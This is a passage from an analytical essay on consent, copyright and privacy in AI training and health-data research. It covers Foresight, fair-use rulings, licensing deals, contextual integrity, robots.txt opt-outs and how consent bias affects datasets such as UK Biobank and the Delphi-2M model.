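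Foresight was still paused in late 2026. In a preprint published that August, the researchers said they had trained several versions and run initial tests before losing access, but had not asked to export the results, according to *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a campaign group fiercely critical of the project. The group's later post, *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), adds that nobody has submitted the project for approval. The group also reports that the regulator accepted Foresight as a Covid project and held NHS England responsible for the data. In response to an information request, the regulator released only part of its correspondence about the model (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

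The government has since widened the use of the Covid data, but in a way that doesn't help Foresight. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) allows approved studies to receive a participant's data if the participant, or someone acting on their behalf, has explicitly consented. The government also wants individual practices to make fewer of the decisions. Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026) records that in March 2026 a minister told Parliament of plans for national and regional decisions about access to health service data for secondary uses. The plans resemble the national authority that Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed.

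Foresight would probably have passed most of their tests, since its purpose was valuable and its security was tight. But those tests measure risk to patients and give little weight to what the health service had told patients. A waiver, like broad consent, can come with a promise about scope, and researchers who exceed that scope can lose trust even if no data leaks.

### Whether chatbots count as a rescue

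An AI company could adapt the argument by pointing out that a forum post places no burden on its writer once it is online. Together, such posts produce models that help people learn, write software and understand a diagnosis. The argument's second step also gives a writer a reason to contribute even though one post makes no measurable difference.

But much of what a chatbot does is more like buying the unicorn than saving the child. A better cover letter helps the user, but nobody has a duty to provide one to a stranger. The argument is stronger for medical advice where doctors are scarce, although collecting a general-purpose corpus doesn't commit the developer to using it that way.

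Private profit alone doesn't defeat the argument, because drug companies also profit from medical research. Commercial models already learn from patients' records. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, trained an earlier model on the records of 118 million patients, drawn from a pool covering 310 health systems, according to *TWICE*. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Mankowski, Ramsis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that predicts illness in children and death in adults. These models at least serve a medical purpose. Under a solidarity-based defence, Epic should also return part of any profit to the patients or the public.

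The risks to contributors vary much more in training on text than in health research. The risk is small for most forum members, though language models sometimes repeat personal details from their training text. But a freelance translator may lose her income to a model trained on her translations. Health research carries no closely similar risk, because a study of diabetes doesn't take work away from people with diabetes.

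A committee applying the risk-graded scheme to text might waive consent for old pseudonymous posts with the personal details removed. It would be more likely to require permission for novels and newspapers, since the possible losses are larger and publishers are easy to find. But no such committee exists for commercial training, so developers judge the risks and benefits of their own projects. Foresight also stayed inside its secure system, whereas a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

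### Fair use and the authors' settlement

American copyright law permits some copying without consent or payment, under a doctrine called fair use. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for the original. Three trial judges applied these factors to AI training in 2025 and reached different conclusions.

In February, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence for using Thomson Reuters's summaries of court cases to build a rival legal research tool. The tool was not a generative model. Ross appealed. In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training language models on books was fair use because it used them for a very different purpose. He found that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated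 copies for a permanent library was not.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Trial court rulings like these don't bind other courts.

Like the public-benefit argument, fair use weighs the value of the copying against the harm it causes, but the harm that counts is mainly economic. A poet who hated the idea of a machine imitating her but could show no lost sales would have a weak case.

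Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Judge William Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. The payment compensates rightholders for the pirated copies rather than for the training, which he had already found lawful, and it doesn't license future use. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book, his ruling would have required no further payment. The settlement covers only books with a registered copyright, so it pays nothing for blogs or forum posts.

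### Paying without asking

Under a compulsory licence, anyone may use a work without permission but must pay for it. The United States has had one for songs since 1909. Once a song is on sale, other musicians can record their own versions if they pay an official rate, and the songwriter can't refuse.

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry proposed adding a similar licence for AI training to the country's copyright law. Developers would be allowed to train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and rightholders would not be able to opt out. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would pass it on to rightholders. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying but let rightholders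 opt out.

A compulsory licence spares developers the cost of negotiating with millions of people and gives small publishers the same rate as large ones. But the individual payments could be tiny. Suppose a developer earned $10 billion a year and paid 2% of it, or $200 million, to everyone whose writing was in a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. If each token earned the same amount, a 1,000-word post would receive about four cents a year and a 100,000-word novel a little over four dollars. A fund could pay more for novels, but it would need a way to judge how valuable each text was for training.

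A royalty based on tokens differs from the compensation that Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed, which would go to people who had suffered harm. It would pay the same to a translator who lost her job as to one who became more productive. A public fund for displaced workers might compensate for job loss better, but it would not recognise a right to payment for the work itself.

Whether payment can replace permission depends on why the writer objects. Payment may satisfy someone who objects that a company profits from unpaid work, which Loakman and Lin suggest is part of the public's objection. It doesn't satisfy a pacifist who refuses to help train a model that an army might use, and the Indian plan would give her a royalty but no way to refuse. The money would go to whoever owns the copyright. If a newspaper prints a patient's account of her illness, the publisher may be paid when a developer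 trains on the article, and the patient would probably receive nothing.

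## Which of the people behind a text must agree

A patient whose story appears in a newspaper is one of several people with a claim on the text. A developer who wants consent to train on it, or is willing to pay, has to know which of them must agree.

Joan, an invented member of an online forum for people with hereditary cancer, posts that she carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She adds that her sister Carol had a mastectomy in March and hasn't told her employer. The company that owns the forum licenses its posts to an AI company. Later, a newspaper that also licenses its articles to an AI company quotes two sentences from the post in an article about waiting times.

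### Five claims on one post

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, an audit of a huge public collection of captioned web images, distinguishes the person the material is about from the copyright owner, the uploader and the site's host. That person often doesn't know what the others have done. Someone also later quoted Joan's post, so it has five claimants, though one person can fill several of these roles.

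| Claimant | In the example | Ground of the claim | What a yes can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Joan | Authorship | Use of her writing and of the facts about herself |
| Person described | Carol | Privacy | Use of the facts about Carol |
| Site owner | The forum company | Contract with members, property in its servers | Access to the forum's copy |
| Copyright holder | Joan, unless she has signed her rights away | Property | Copying of the wording |
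| Later quoter | The newspaper | Authorship and property in its own article | Copying of the article, apart from Joan's sentences |

Like most forum members, Joan is both the author and the copyright holder. These roles can be separated, for example when a scientist transfers copyright in a paper to a journal. The journal can then license the copying, but in much of Europe the scientist keeps "moral rights", such as the right to be named.

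If Joan agrees to training, the AI company may use her words, but Carol can still object to what they reveal about her. Carol's agreement wouldn't authorise anyone to copy Joan's prose. The forum company can pass on only the rights its members gave it, and Carol never joined. The newspaper was probably entitled to quote Joan without asking, but it doesn't own the two sentences it quoted.

Refusals are just as limited. If Joan deletes her post, the quotation stays in the newspaper, and so do any replies that repeat what she wrote. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. If all of Alice's messages are deleted, Bob's reply still mentions the divorce, and even if the whole conversation is deleted, there is another in which Bob tells Charlie. Brown and colleagues conclude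 that individuals can't give informed consent to training, because nobody can decide how other people's texts about them will be handled. They would train models only on text explicitly intended for fully public use.

That rule would keep private messages out, but it depends on whose intention counts. Joan may have wanted the whole world to read her post, including the part about Carol's mastectomy. Brown and colleagues themselves mention doxing, in which someone deliberately makes another person's private details public to hurt them.

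When responsibility is divided among so many parties, each can say that another is responsible. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that someone found their medical records in an earlier image collection, LAION-5B, and asked to have them removed. One of the collection's developers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible, since LAION had published only links to the images.

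European data protection law distinguishes between the sisters. The GDPR forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public" about herself. Joan arguably did that with her own diagnosis, but she couldn't do it for Carol.

Giving everyone in the table a veto would go too far. If five people had to agree and each independently said yes 80% of the time, only about 33% of texts could be used. A veto for the person described would also let a violent father keep his daughter's memoir out of a corpus. Carol mainly has an interest in nobody learning about her operation from the model, and the developer can protect most of that interest by removing the details that identify her. But such details are hard to remove reliably. The image collection's face-blurring tool missed at least 100 million faces by the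 audit's estimate, and detecting a face is easier than recognizing that "my sister", next to Joan's username, means Carol.

### Relatives, in blood and in text

Geneticists met this problem first. If Joan inherited her BRCA1 variant from a parent, her sister Carol has about a one in two chance of carrying it too. So whenever Joan gives a blood sample, she discloses something about Carol, even if she never mentions her. DNA can also reveal who somebody's relatives are. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018), Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied a database of 1.28 million people and found that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent turned up a third cousin or closer relative.

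Biobanks nevertheless usually ask only the donor. In a rare exception, a daughter in Iceland won a say in the use of her dead father's records. He had died in 1991, and in 2000, while she was still a child, her guardian wrote to ask the country's Medical Director of Health to keep her father's medical and genetic information out of the national database. The Director refused because, as stated in the notes to the original bill, people were not meant to opt out for their dead parents.

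The Icelandic Supreme Court rejected the claim she made on her father's behalf because personal rights in Iceland end at death unless a statute says otherwise. It upheld her own privacy claim. The state had offered no expert evidence against her argument about inherited traits, and the database law neither granted nor ruled out an objection like hers. The judges also found that the law protected anonymity too weakly.

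The court did not have to resolve a disagreement within the family. Two of the father's sons had consented in writing to the case, and the father could no longer say what he wanted. If he had been alive and keen to contribute his records, he would also have had a strong claim, and the judgment gives little help in weighing it against his daughter's. She might also have lost if the law had protected people better against identification.

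Carol's claim resembles the daughter's, with two differences. Joan's DNA only makes it more likely that Carol carries the variant, whereas readers of Joan's post learn directly what happened to Carol. But a developer can cut the sentence about Carol and keep the rest of the post, while Joan's genome would not be a useful sample without the shared half.

### Whether publishing is permission

A defender of training can reply that Joan has already given permission. She posted on a page that anyone could read, including a journalist or her employer. If she had wanted a smaller audience, she could have joined a forum that required a password. Search engines have copied and indexed public pages since the 1990s, so people who publish on the web know, or should know, that machines will process what they write.

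*Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of MIT Press authors in which one said that "ideas should spread and play with as many other ideas as possible". The respondents disagreed about whether a book that is free to read is also free to train on. One wrote that open access "should not mean Open to Theft of ideas or Credit".

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), is the best-developed answer to the claim that any use of public information is permitted. On this theory, people lose privacy when information about them moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting it came from, not whenever it moves. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person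 it is about, the kind of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which it moves. Consent is one possible transmission principle, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal duty.

| Feature | When Joan posts | When the forum licenses the post |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Joan | The forum company |
| Recipient | Other patients, and anyone who visits | An AI company |
| Subject | Joan and Carol | Joan and Carol |
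| Type of information | Illness and genetic risk | Illness and genetic risk |
| Transmission principle | Members share in exchange for support | Sale |

Three of the five features have changed, so under the theory the licence is a breach at first sight. Nissenbaum uses the same comparison to rebut the argument that courts may put their paper records online because "public is public". Anyone could read the paper records, but they had to go to the courthouse.

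An apparent breach can still be justified. The next step is to compare whose interests the old and new flows of information serve, how they affect values such as fairness and freedom, and how well they serve the purposes of the setting. A patient forum exists to help sick people. If members stop describing their symptoms because they learn that their posts train chatbots, the licence damages the forum. But if the chatbot explains BRCA1 well to thousands of frightened people, it serves a similar purpose. Nissenbaum accepts that healthcare's purposes can sometimes override a patient's wishes, for instance when doctors report an infectious disease.

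The theory is harder to apply to a company that reuses data it already holds. If the forum company trained its own chatbot on the posts, no outside firm would receive them, and the main change would be in how the company used them. Secondary use like this is hard to describe without counting use as a feature. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add it as the sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded.

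The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that the theory would favour companies if courts adopted it. A judge has to compare a new technology with an older setting, and the choice of setting can decide the case. Joan's lawyer would compare a patient forum to a support group, where people don't repeat what they hear, and the company's lawyer would compare it to a newspaper's letters page. Diamantis expects the side with more money and practice to win more of these arguments over many cases. In a 2019 article, Nissenbaum partly anticipates the problem by allowing an analyst to skip the comparison and consider interests, values and purposes directly, but lawyers can argue about those as well.

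It is also unclear whether ordinary people judge privacy this way. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared their chatbot conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, purpose, content, location and safeguards. Asking for consent, anonymizing the data and removing personal details all made the sharing seem more appropriate. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. Nissenbaum cites two earlier studies in which people paid attention to all five features. Tran and colleagues' participants rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than social media posts, and may have disliked the sharing so much that the recipient hardly mattered.

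I find no version of the publishing argument that reaches Carol.

 She published nothing, so at most it shows that Joan gave permission for herself.

### What writers expect, and the deals companies sign

Most surveyed writers don't regard publication as permission to train. The MIT Press survey went to about 6,000 authors in late 2024 and received over 850 responses. Half of the respondents were open to licensing their books on conditions such as payment and credit. Only 3% accepted training with no consent, payment or credit, and another 3% would accept credit alone.

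British writers gave similar answers. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers, surveyed 13,574 members in 2024. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 91% wanted developers to ask permission and 77% didn't know whether their work had already been used. About 81% would welcome a collective licence, though the society would have an obvious interest in running one. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on a 2025 survey of 258 novelists and 74 people in publishing, in which 86% preferred an opt-in system. Nearly half of the novelists wanted a union or society to handle licensing for them.

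These are professional writers who chose to answer, and their livelihoods are at stake. Forum members may care less about payment, but some are angry when they find out late. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, includes one from a user who had "only just found out" about a platform's partnership with an AI company, which had already covered the site's posts for two years.

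Deals to license text for AI training mostly follow contract and copyright law. Reddit's users own their posts but give Reddit a licence that it can pass on, which it does in its agreement with Google, reportedly worth about $60 million a year. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, covers articles from newspapers such as The Wall Street Journal and The Times. A publisher generally owns what its staff write, so it doesn't need new permission from the reporter, and it doesn't ask the people the reporter interviewed.

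Book publishers have differed over whether to ask authors for their consent. In 2024 the academic publisher Taylor & Francis gave Microsoft access to its content for an initial fee of $10 million, and some authors complained that nobody had consulted them. HarperCollins asked some of its non-fiction authors to opt in, offering $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Draft2Digital, which distributes self-published books, asked its authors whether they wanted such deals at all. Jane Friedman's *Draft2Digital Surveys Authors About AI Training and Releases Results* quotes Draft2Digital's chief executive as saying that the company's terms grant it only the rights needed to distribute the books, so it could not decide for the authors.

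*The Third Option* (2026) proposes that journals ask researchers about training just after accepting a paper, while they are still in touch. That would avoid having to trace authors years later. A forum could similarly ask members when they join and license only the posts of those who agree. This would give Joan a real choice but not Carol, and none of the deals above gives people like Carol a say.

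### Who sets the web's signals

Without a deal, a developer who wants to respect refusals has to rely on robots.txt and similar signals. These come from the site, and often even its owner hasn't chosen them. Lawenda surveyed 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites, found few opt-outs, and traced who had set them.

Lawenda collected each site's robots.txt and other files and tags that can carry a refusal, then compared them with templates used by web platforms and hosting companies. This sorted the opt-outs into four groups:

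- **Vendor defaults**, which a platform writes unless the site owner changes them.
- **Vendor options**, which the owner has to switch on.
- **Shared files**, which match no known template but are identical on at least two sites.
- **Individual files**, which appear on only one site.

Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from one online shop platform, Shoptet, whose preselected settings allow search engines and refuse AI training. Archived copies show that the refusal appeared on its shops in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%. The platforms explain most of the difference between these two countries and Germany, so the higher Czech rate does not show that Czechs object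 to AI training more than Germans do.

Lawenda calls a signal that an intermediary sets for its users "delegated consent". "Delegated" is too strong a word, since many of the users may not know that they have delegated anything. The term also applies when the intermediary sets no signal. If a platform writes no refusal, a shop on it is open to crawlers, whatever the shop's owner would have preferred.

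Individual files look more like deliberate decisions, but 43% of those checked were machine-generated. The four groups therefore overstate how many refusals owners wrote themselves.

To measure how many opt-outs the Common Crawl lists had missed, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's public register, and 7,787 responded. In this sample 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list, so the list had missed about a third of the opt-outs. The list also overstated the role of defaults, which accounted for 71% of its opt-outs but 30% of those in the random sample, where individual files accounted for 47%. The random sample is the better guide to Slovakia, and it suggests that platforms make many of the decisions, but not most. The other four countries don't publish full registers, so nobody knows how far off their figures are.

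Popular sites opt out of AI training much more often than others. Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the web's most visited domains, opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31% opted out. Possible reasons are that large sites have lawyers and technical staff, and that their content may be worth more to developers.

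Lawenda didn't ask owners what they wanted, and some shopkeepers may have seen Shoptet's setting and been glad to leave it on. The survey covers a single month and can't detect sites that block crawlers through their network provider instead of a file. The platforms' influence and the total number of refusals could both be larger than it found.

Even a refusal that an owner wrote personally may not express what the members want. Reddit's robots.txt disallows most crawlers while the company sells access to the same posts, so the file protects the company's bargaining position. If the owner of Joan's forum did the same, a developer would find a refusal in its robots.txt, although the owner was willing to sell and nobody had asked Joan or Carol.

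## How people who consent differ from people who do not

When people can keep their data out of a study, by refusing or by never replying, the study covers a different set of people than it otherwise would. Consent bias is the error that results if people who consent differ from those who do not in a way that matters to the study. For example, if patients who consent to a study of a cholesterol drug take their tablets more reliably than other patients, the drug may look better than it is. Medical researchers can sometimes measure how the two groups differ, because hospitals and disease registries keep records on patients who never agreed to research.

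### How large the error can be

Suppose a fraction *r* of a population consents. The average for the whole population is *r* times the consenters' average plus (1 − *r*) times everyone else's. Subtracting that from the consenters' average gives the error a researcher makes by using consenters alone:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (mean of consenters − mean of non-consenters)

If 40% of people who consent and 20% of everyone else have degrees, a sample of only those who consent overstates the share of graduates. The error is 15.8 percentage points (0.79 × 20) when 21% of people consent, but only 0.9 points when 95.6% do.

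The gap between people who consent and people who refuse may change as the consent rate rises, since the last few refusers can be very unusual. But a high consent rate still limits the error. With 4.4% of people missing, their absence can't shift any percentage by more than 4.4 points.

### Why a bigger dataset does not cure it

The number of people in the sample appears nowhere in that formula, so the error of 15.8 points would be the same in a village or a whole country. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error in a form that lets statisticians compare a huge biased dataset with a small random one:

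error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the dataset, σ (sigma) measures how much the trait varies from person to person, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the trait and being in the dataset. The correlation is close to zero if chance alone decides who gets in. The equation is exact however people entered the dataset. If *f* is the consent rate, the equation gives the same answer as the first formula.

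A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of about σ/√*n*. Setting the two errors equal shows how big a random sample would do as well as the biased dataset:

*n* = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²)

If a dataset covers 30 million people out of 60 million, and being in it has a correlation of 0.05 with some trait, it would estimate the trait's average about as well as a random sample of 400 people (1/0.0025). A correlation of 0.05 is easy to miss. If half the population has the trait, 52.5% of the people in the dataset have it, compared with 47.5% of those outside.

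Meng estimated an even smaller correlation, −0.005, between answering a 2016 American election survey and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would estimate his support only as accurately as a random sample of about 400. In the degree example, where 21% consent, even millions of records would estimate the share of graduates no more accurately than asking seven people at random.

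Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found errors of this kind in real surveys. A survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first Covid vaccination by 17 points in May 2021. A Census Bureau survey of 75,000 people was 14 points too high, whereas a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 was off by only 4 points. In April the Facebook survey had been no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people, but its size gave it a misleadingly small margin of error. These errors came partly from who the surveys could reach, so they don't measure consent bias alone.

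### What studies of medical records found

There is little evidence on who consents to the reuse of medical records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 eligible studies found by searching six databases. Thirteen used opt-in, one used opt-out and one compared the two. Only eight reported how well the people who consented represented the rest, and the reviewers judged that seven of those had tested the differences properly.

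An Australian trial published in 2012 compared opt-in and opt-out consent. The researchers wanted to link children's vaccination records to their hospital visits, and wrote to 1,129 mothers who had recently given birth. They randomly assigned 564 mothers to opt-in and 565 to opt-out. Under opt-in, 120 mothers (21%) agreed. Under opt-out, 25 objected, which left 95.6% of the children in that group in the study.

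Because the letters were assigned at random, the two groups of mothers should have held similar opinions. About 21% of mothers would therefore act to join and 4% would act to stay out. The remaining 74% or so would do neither, so most of the people missing under opt-in hadn't objected.

The mothers who didn't reply were still not a random group. Under opt-in, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to consent as those who had left school by about 16. Mothers aged 40 or over were about four times as likely to consent as those aged 18 to 24, and those in the highest income group were twice as likely as those in the lowest. Under opt-out, the researchers found no significant differences in age, education or income. That finding is weak on its own, because 25 objectors are too few to detect most differences, and the trial didn't test whether bias differed between the two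 procedures. The small number of objectors is more reassuring, because leaving out so few people can barely change an average.

De Man and colleagues conclude that people who consent under opt-in are more likely to be male, educated, well off and healthy. The six sound opt-in comparisons support that description unevenly.

| Characteristic | Opt-in studies that tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
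| Age | 6 | Consenters older in one, younger in two, no difference in three |
| Sex | 4 | Women less likely to consent in one, no difference in three |
| Education | 2 | Consenters better educated in both |
| Income | 2 | Consenters richer in one, no difference in one |
| Deprivation or social status | 2 | Deprived patients less likely to consent in one, no difference in one |
| Ethnicity | 2 | Some minority groups less likely to consent in both |
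| Health | 4 | Non-consenters in poorer health in two, no such finding in the others |

Education is the most consistent difference found between people who consent and people who do not, but the finding is based on two studies, one of Australian mothers and one of young people in Dutch secure care. The claim about men comes from a single British study of anaemia patients.

Even when the consent rate is high, the data can miss a large share of the people with a rare condition. New Zealand's breast cancer registry asked patients for consent during their first hospital visit, and 8,282 of 9,244 women with invasive cancer (89.6%) agreed. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of the women who were left out, compared with 3% of those who consented. By the first formula, using only the consenting patients understates the share with advanced disease by just one percentage point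 (3% instead of 4%), but the missing tenth of patients includes about a third of all the advanced cases. Survival figures based on the consenting women would be too high.

The registry's records don't distinguish women who declined from women whom nobody asked. Among patients aged 80 or over, 26.5% were missing, compared with 8.4% of those under 50. Some doctors may, out of kindness, not have asked frail or dying patients, which would bias the registry just as much as if those patients had refused.

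Other reviews find no consistent profile of people who consent. *Let's get the best quality research we can* (Hill, Turner and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 27 papers on consent to the use of medical records. Men were more likely to agree in seven of the twelve surveys that compared the two groups, and older people in four. But one of the earlier reviews it included found no clear pattern by age, sex, income, education or health across 17 studies.

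Because of this variation, no single correction for consent bias works for every study, but a team that knows the ages and diagnoses of its own non-consenters can still adjust for both. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, a Dutch study of research on leftover tissue, therefore goes too far when it concludes from the variation that researchers can't correct for consent bias.

### When a refusal is mistaken for something else

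The Dutch national Covid vaccination register could include vaccinated people only with their consent. In *Informed consent for national registration of COVID-19 vaccination caused information bias*, van Werkhoven, de Gier and colleagues (2024) explain that vaccinated people who refused were counted as unvaccinated instead of being left out of the data. This distorted estimates of how well the vaccine worked, mostly for older adults.

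An invented example shows why age would matter. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 older people are vaccinated and 50 of those refuse registration. The register would count 100 people as unvaccinated, although half of them have had the vaccine. If the vaccine cuts the risk of hospital admission from 10% to 1%, the apparent risk among the "unvaccinated" is only 5.5%, and the vaccine seems to be 82% effective instead of 90%. In a younger group of 1,000 with 600 people vaccinated and the same rate of refusal, the estimate would be about 89%, because people who are actually unvaccinated far outnumber the refusers.

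Van Werkhoven and colleagues estimated the error and corrected for it. An anonymous count of refusals by age in the register would have made the correction easier while still respecting each refusal.

### Who joined UK Biobank

UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people, and about 5.5% of them joined. In 2017, Anna Fry and colleagues compared the participants with the British population. Participants were less likely to smoke, be obese or live in a deprived area. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. Participants are also more likely to be white, and are better educated on average, than the population as a whole.

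Because 94.5% of the people invited did not take part, the first formula gives an error nearly as large as the difference between volunteers and everyone else. Much of that difference probably comes from the effort of joining, which meant visiting an assessment centre for tests and interviews. A biobank that only asked permission to use existing records might attract a more typical group.

UK Biobank's volunteers are too unrepresentative for its raw figures to show how common a disease is in Britain. But most researchers use it to study associations, such as the link between smoking and heart disease, and these can be estimated accurately even from a very unrepresentative sample. If smoking doubles the risk of heart disease for volunteers and non-volunteers alike, a shortage of smokers in the sample doesn't change that ratio.

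In 2020, David Batty and colleagues compared UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish health surveys that had a much higher response rate, averaging 68%. The links between established risk factors and later death were similar in the two sources.

Sjoerd van Alten and colleagues (2024) compared UK Biobank with census records and found that some associations had the opposite sign in UK Biobank. Older participants reported better health than younger ones, whereas older people in the census reported worse health. A likely reason is that many older people who were ill stayed at home, while younger people with health problems could still get to an assessment centre. When two traits both affect whether people join, the relationship between those traits among participants can differ from the one in the whole population.

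Random assignment doesn't remove every problem of this kind. *Inconvenient Samples*, a study of parental consent for research on preschool children, points out that the children whose parents agree may respond to a treatment more or less strongly than other children. An experiment could then measure the treatment's effect on its participants correctly but still give the wrong figure for children in general.

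Reweighting is the usual correction. Van Alten and colleagues used the census to estimate how likely each kind of person was to join, then gave more weight to participants who resembled the people who did not. On average, this removed 87% of the bias in the associations they checked.

In the degree example, graduates make up 40% of the sample but only about 24% of the whole population. Weighting corrects their share by counting each graduate as 0.6 of a person and each non-graduate as about 1.26. It corrects other results only if the non-graduates who consented resemble those who didn't. A man with no qualifications who travels across a city to give blood for research may be healthier, or more trusting of doctors, than neighbours with the same schooling.

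Weighting can leave large errors, as it did in the vaccination surveys. The Census Bureau weighted its answers to match the adult population by education, race, age and sex, but its estimate was still off by 14 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues infer that the mix of people in the sample can't explain all of the error.

### A model trained on volunteers

Delphi-2M was trained on data from UK Biobank's volunteers, so it can help show how their selection affects an AI model. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025), Shmatko, Jung and colleagues built it by modifying GPT-2, an early language model. Like Foresight, it predicts the next event in a person's medical history. It also estimates when that event will happen, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases. The team trained it on data from 402,799 participants and used the other 100,639 for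 validation and for choosing its settings.

They then ran the model, without retraining it, on registry data for 1.93 million people in Denmark. Danish registries collect diagnoses from the entire population, so nobody had to volunteer. They scored the model by how often it gave a higher risk to a person who later developed a disease than to one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.69 in the comparable British test and 0.67 in Denmark.

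That small drop suggests that most of what Delphi-2M learned about the order of diseases holds outside a group of healthy volunteers. Selection may not be the main cause of the drop, because the Danish data lacked information on smoking, drinking and weight, and the two countries' health systems differ.

However, the score only measures whether the model ranks people correctly, so a model that halved its estimate of everyone's risk would score the same. Learning from unusually healthy people is likely to cause that sort of error, and a good score in Denmark can't rule it out.

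Shmatko and colleagues found errors in the model's predicted levels of risk. UK Biobank recruited living people, mostly aged 40 to 70, and then obtained their earlier medical histories. Anyone who had died young was missing, so the training data contained no deaths before recruitment. This gap affects the model's estimates of mortality, and also its figures for cancers and other diseases that often kill, since only survivors could join. Any study that asks people for consent in person and then uses their past records has this problem, because people who have already died can't consent.

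The model also learned a bias that removing the consent requirement would not have fixed, because it came from missing hospital records. Some participants' files lacked these records, and the model used the gap as a clue. It predicted septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that doctors nearly always diagnose in hospital, eight times as often for people who had any other hospital record as for people who had none. Part of this difference may be real, because people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but part of it reflects only which files UK Biobank had managed to obtain.

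The researchers also used Delphi-2M to invent medical histories and trained a second model on those alone. It performed nearly as well as Delphi-2M on real participants. Invented histories may protect privacy, but they can't correct for the absence of people who never joined, because Delphi-2M had learned only from those who did. Foresight would have avoided most of this selection because its researchers didn't have to ask each patient for consent.

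### Whether consent bias justifies a waiver

Researchers who want to use records without consent often cite consent bias as a reason. Rothstein and Shoben (2013) argue in *Does Consent Bias Research?* that the bias is usually smaller than these researchers claim and that ordinary statistical methods can usually account for it. They think it is reasonable to accept any remaining error for the sake of ethical research.

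They base part of their case on an imaginary study of whether blood donors exercise more than other people. Rolf Groenwold and colleagues replied in *How and when does consent bias research?* (2013) that the same study could produce a wide range of biases. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who side with Groenwold, report that many of the possible values were extremely high.

A simplified version with different numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose giving blood and exercising are unrelated, and each of the four possible groups contains 100 people.

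| Group | Consent in case A | Consent in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who exercise | 100 | 80 |
| Donors who don't exercise | 80 | 100 |
| Non-donors who exercise | 80 | 100 |
| Non-donors who don't exercise | 60 | 40 |

In both cases, 90% of donors and 70% of non-donors consent, as do 90% of people who exercise and 70% of people who don't. These rates alone don't determine the bias. Among people who consent, the odds that a donor exercises, divided by the odds that a non-donor does, are 0.94 in case A and 0.32 in case B, while the correct value is 1. A researcher would find almost no link between giving blood and exercise in case A, but in case B would conclude that blood donors are much less likely to exercise.

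Rothstein and Shoben could fairly call case B odd, since it's hard to see why people who do both things would be less willing to take part than people who do only one. Groenwold and colleagues reply that nobody can check whether they are. The researchers don't know which refusers exercise or give blood, so they can only partly correct the result, using indirect evidence. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about Meng's correlation, which nobody can calculate from the sample alone.

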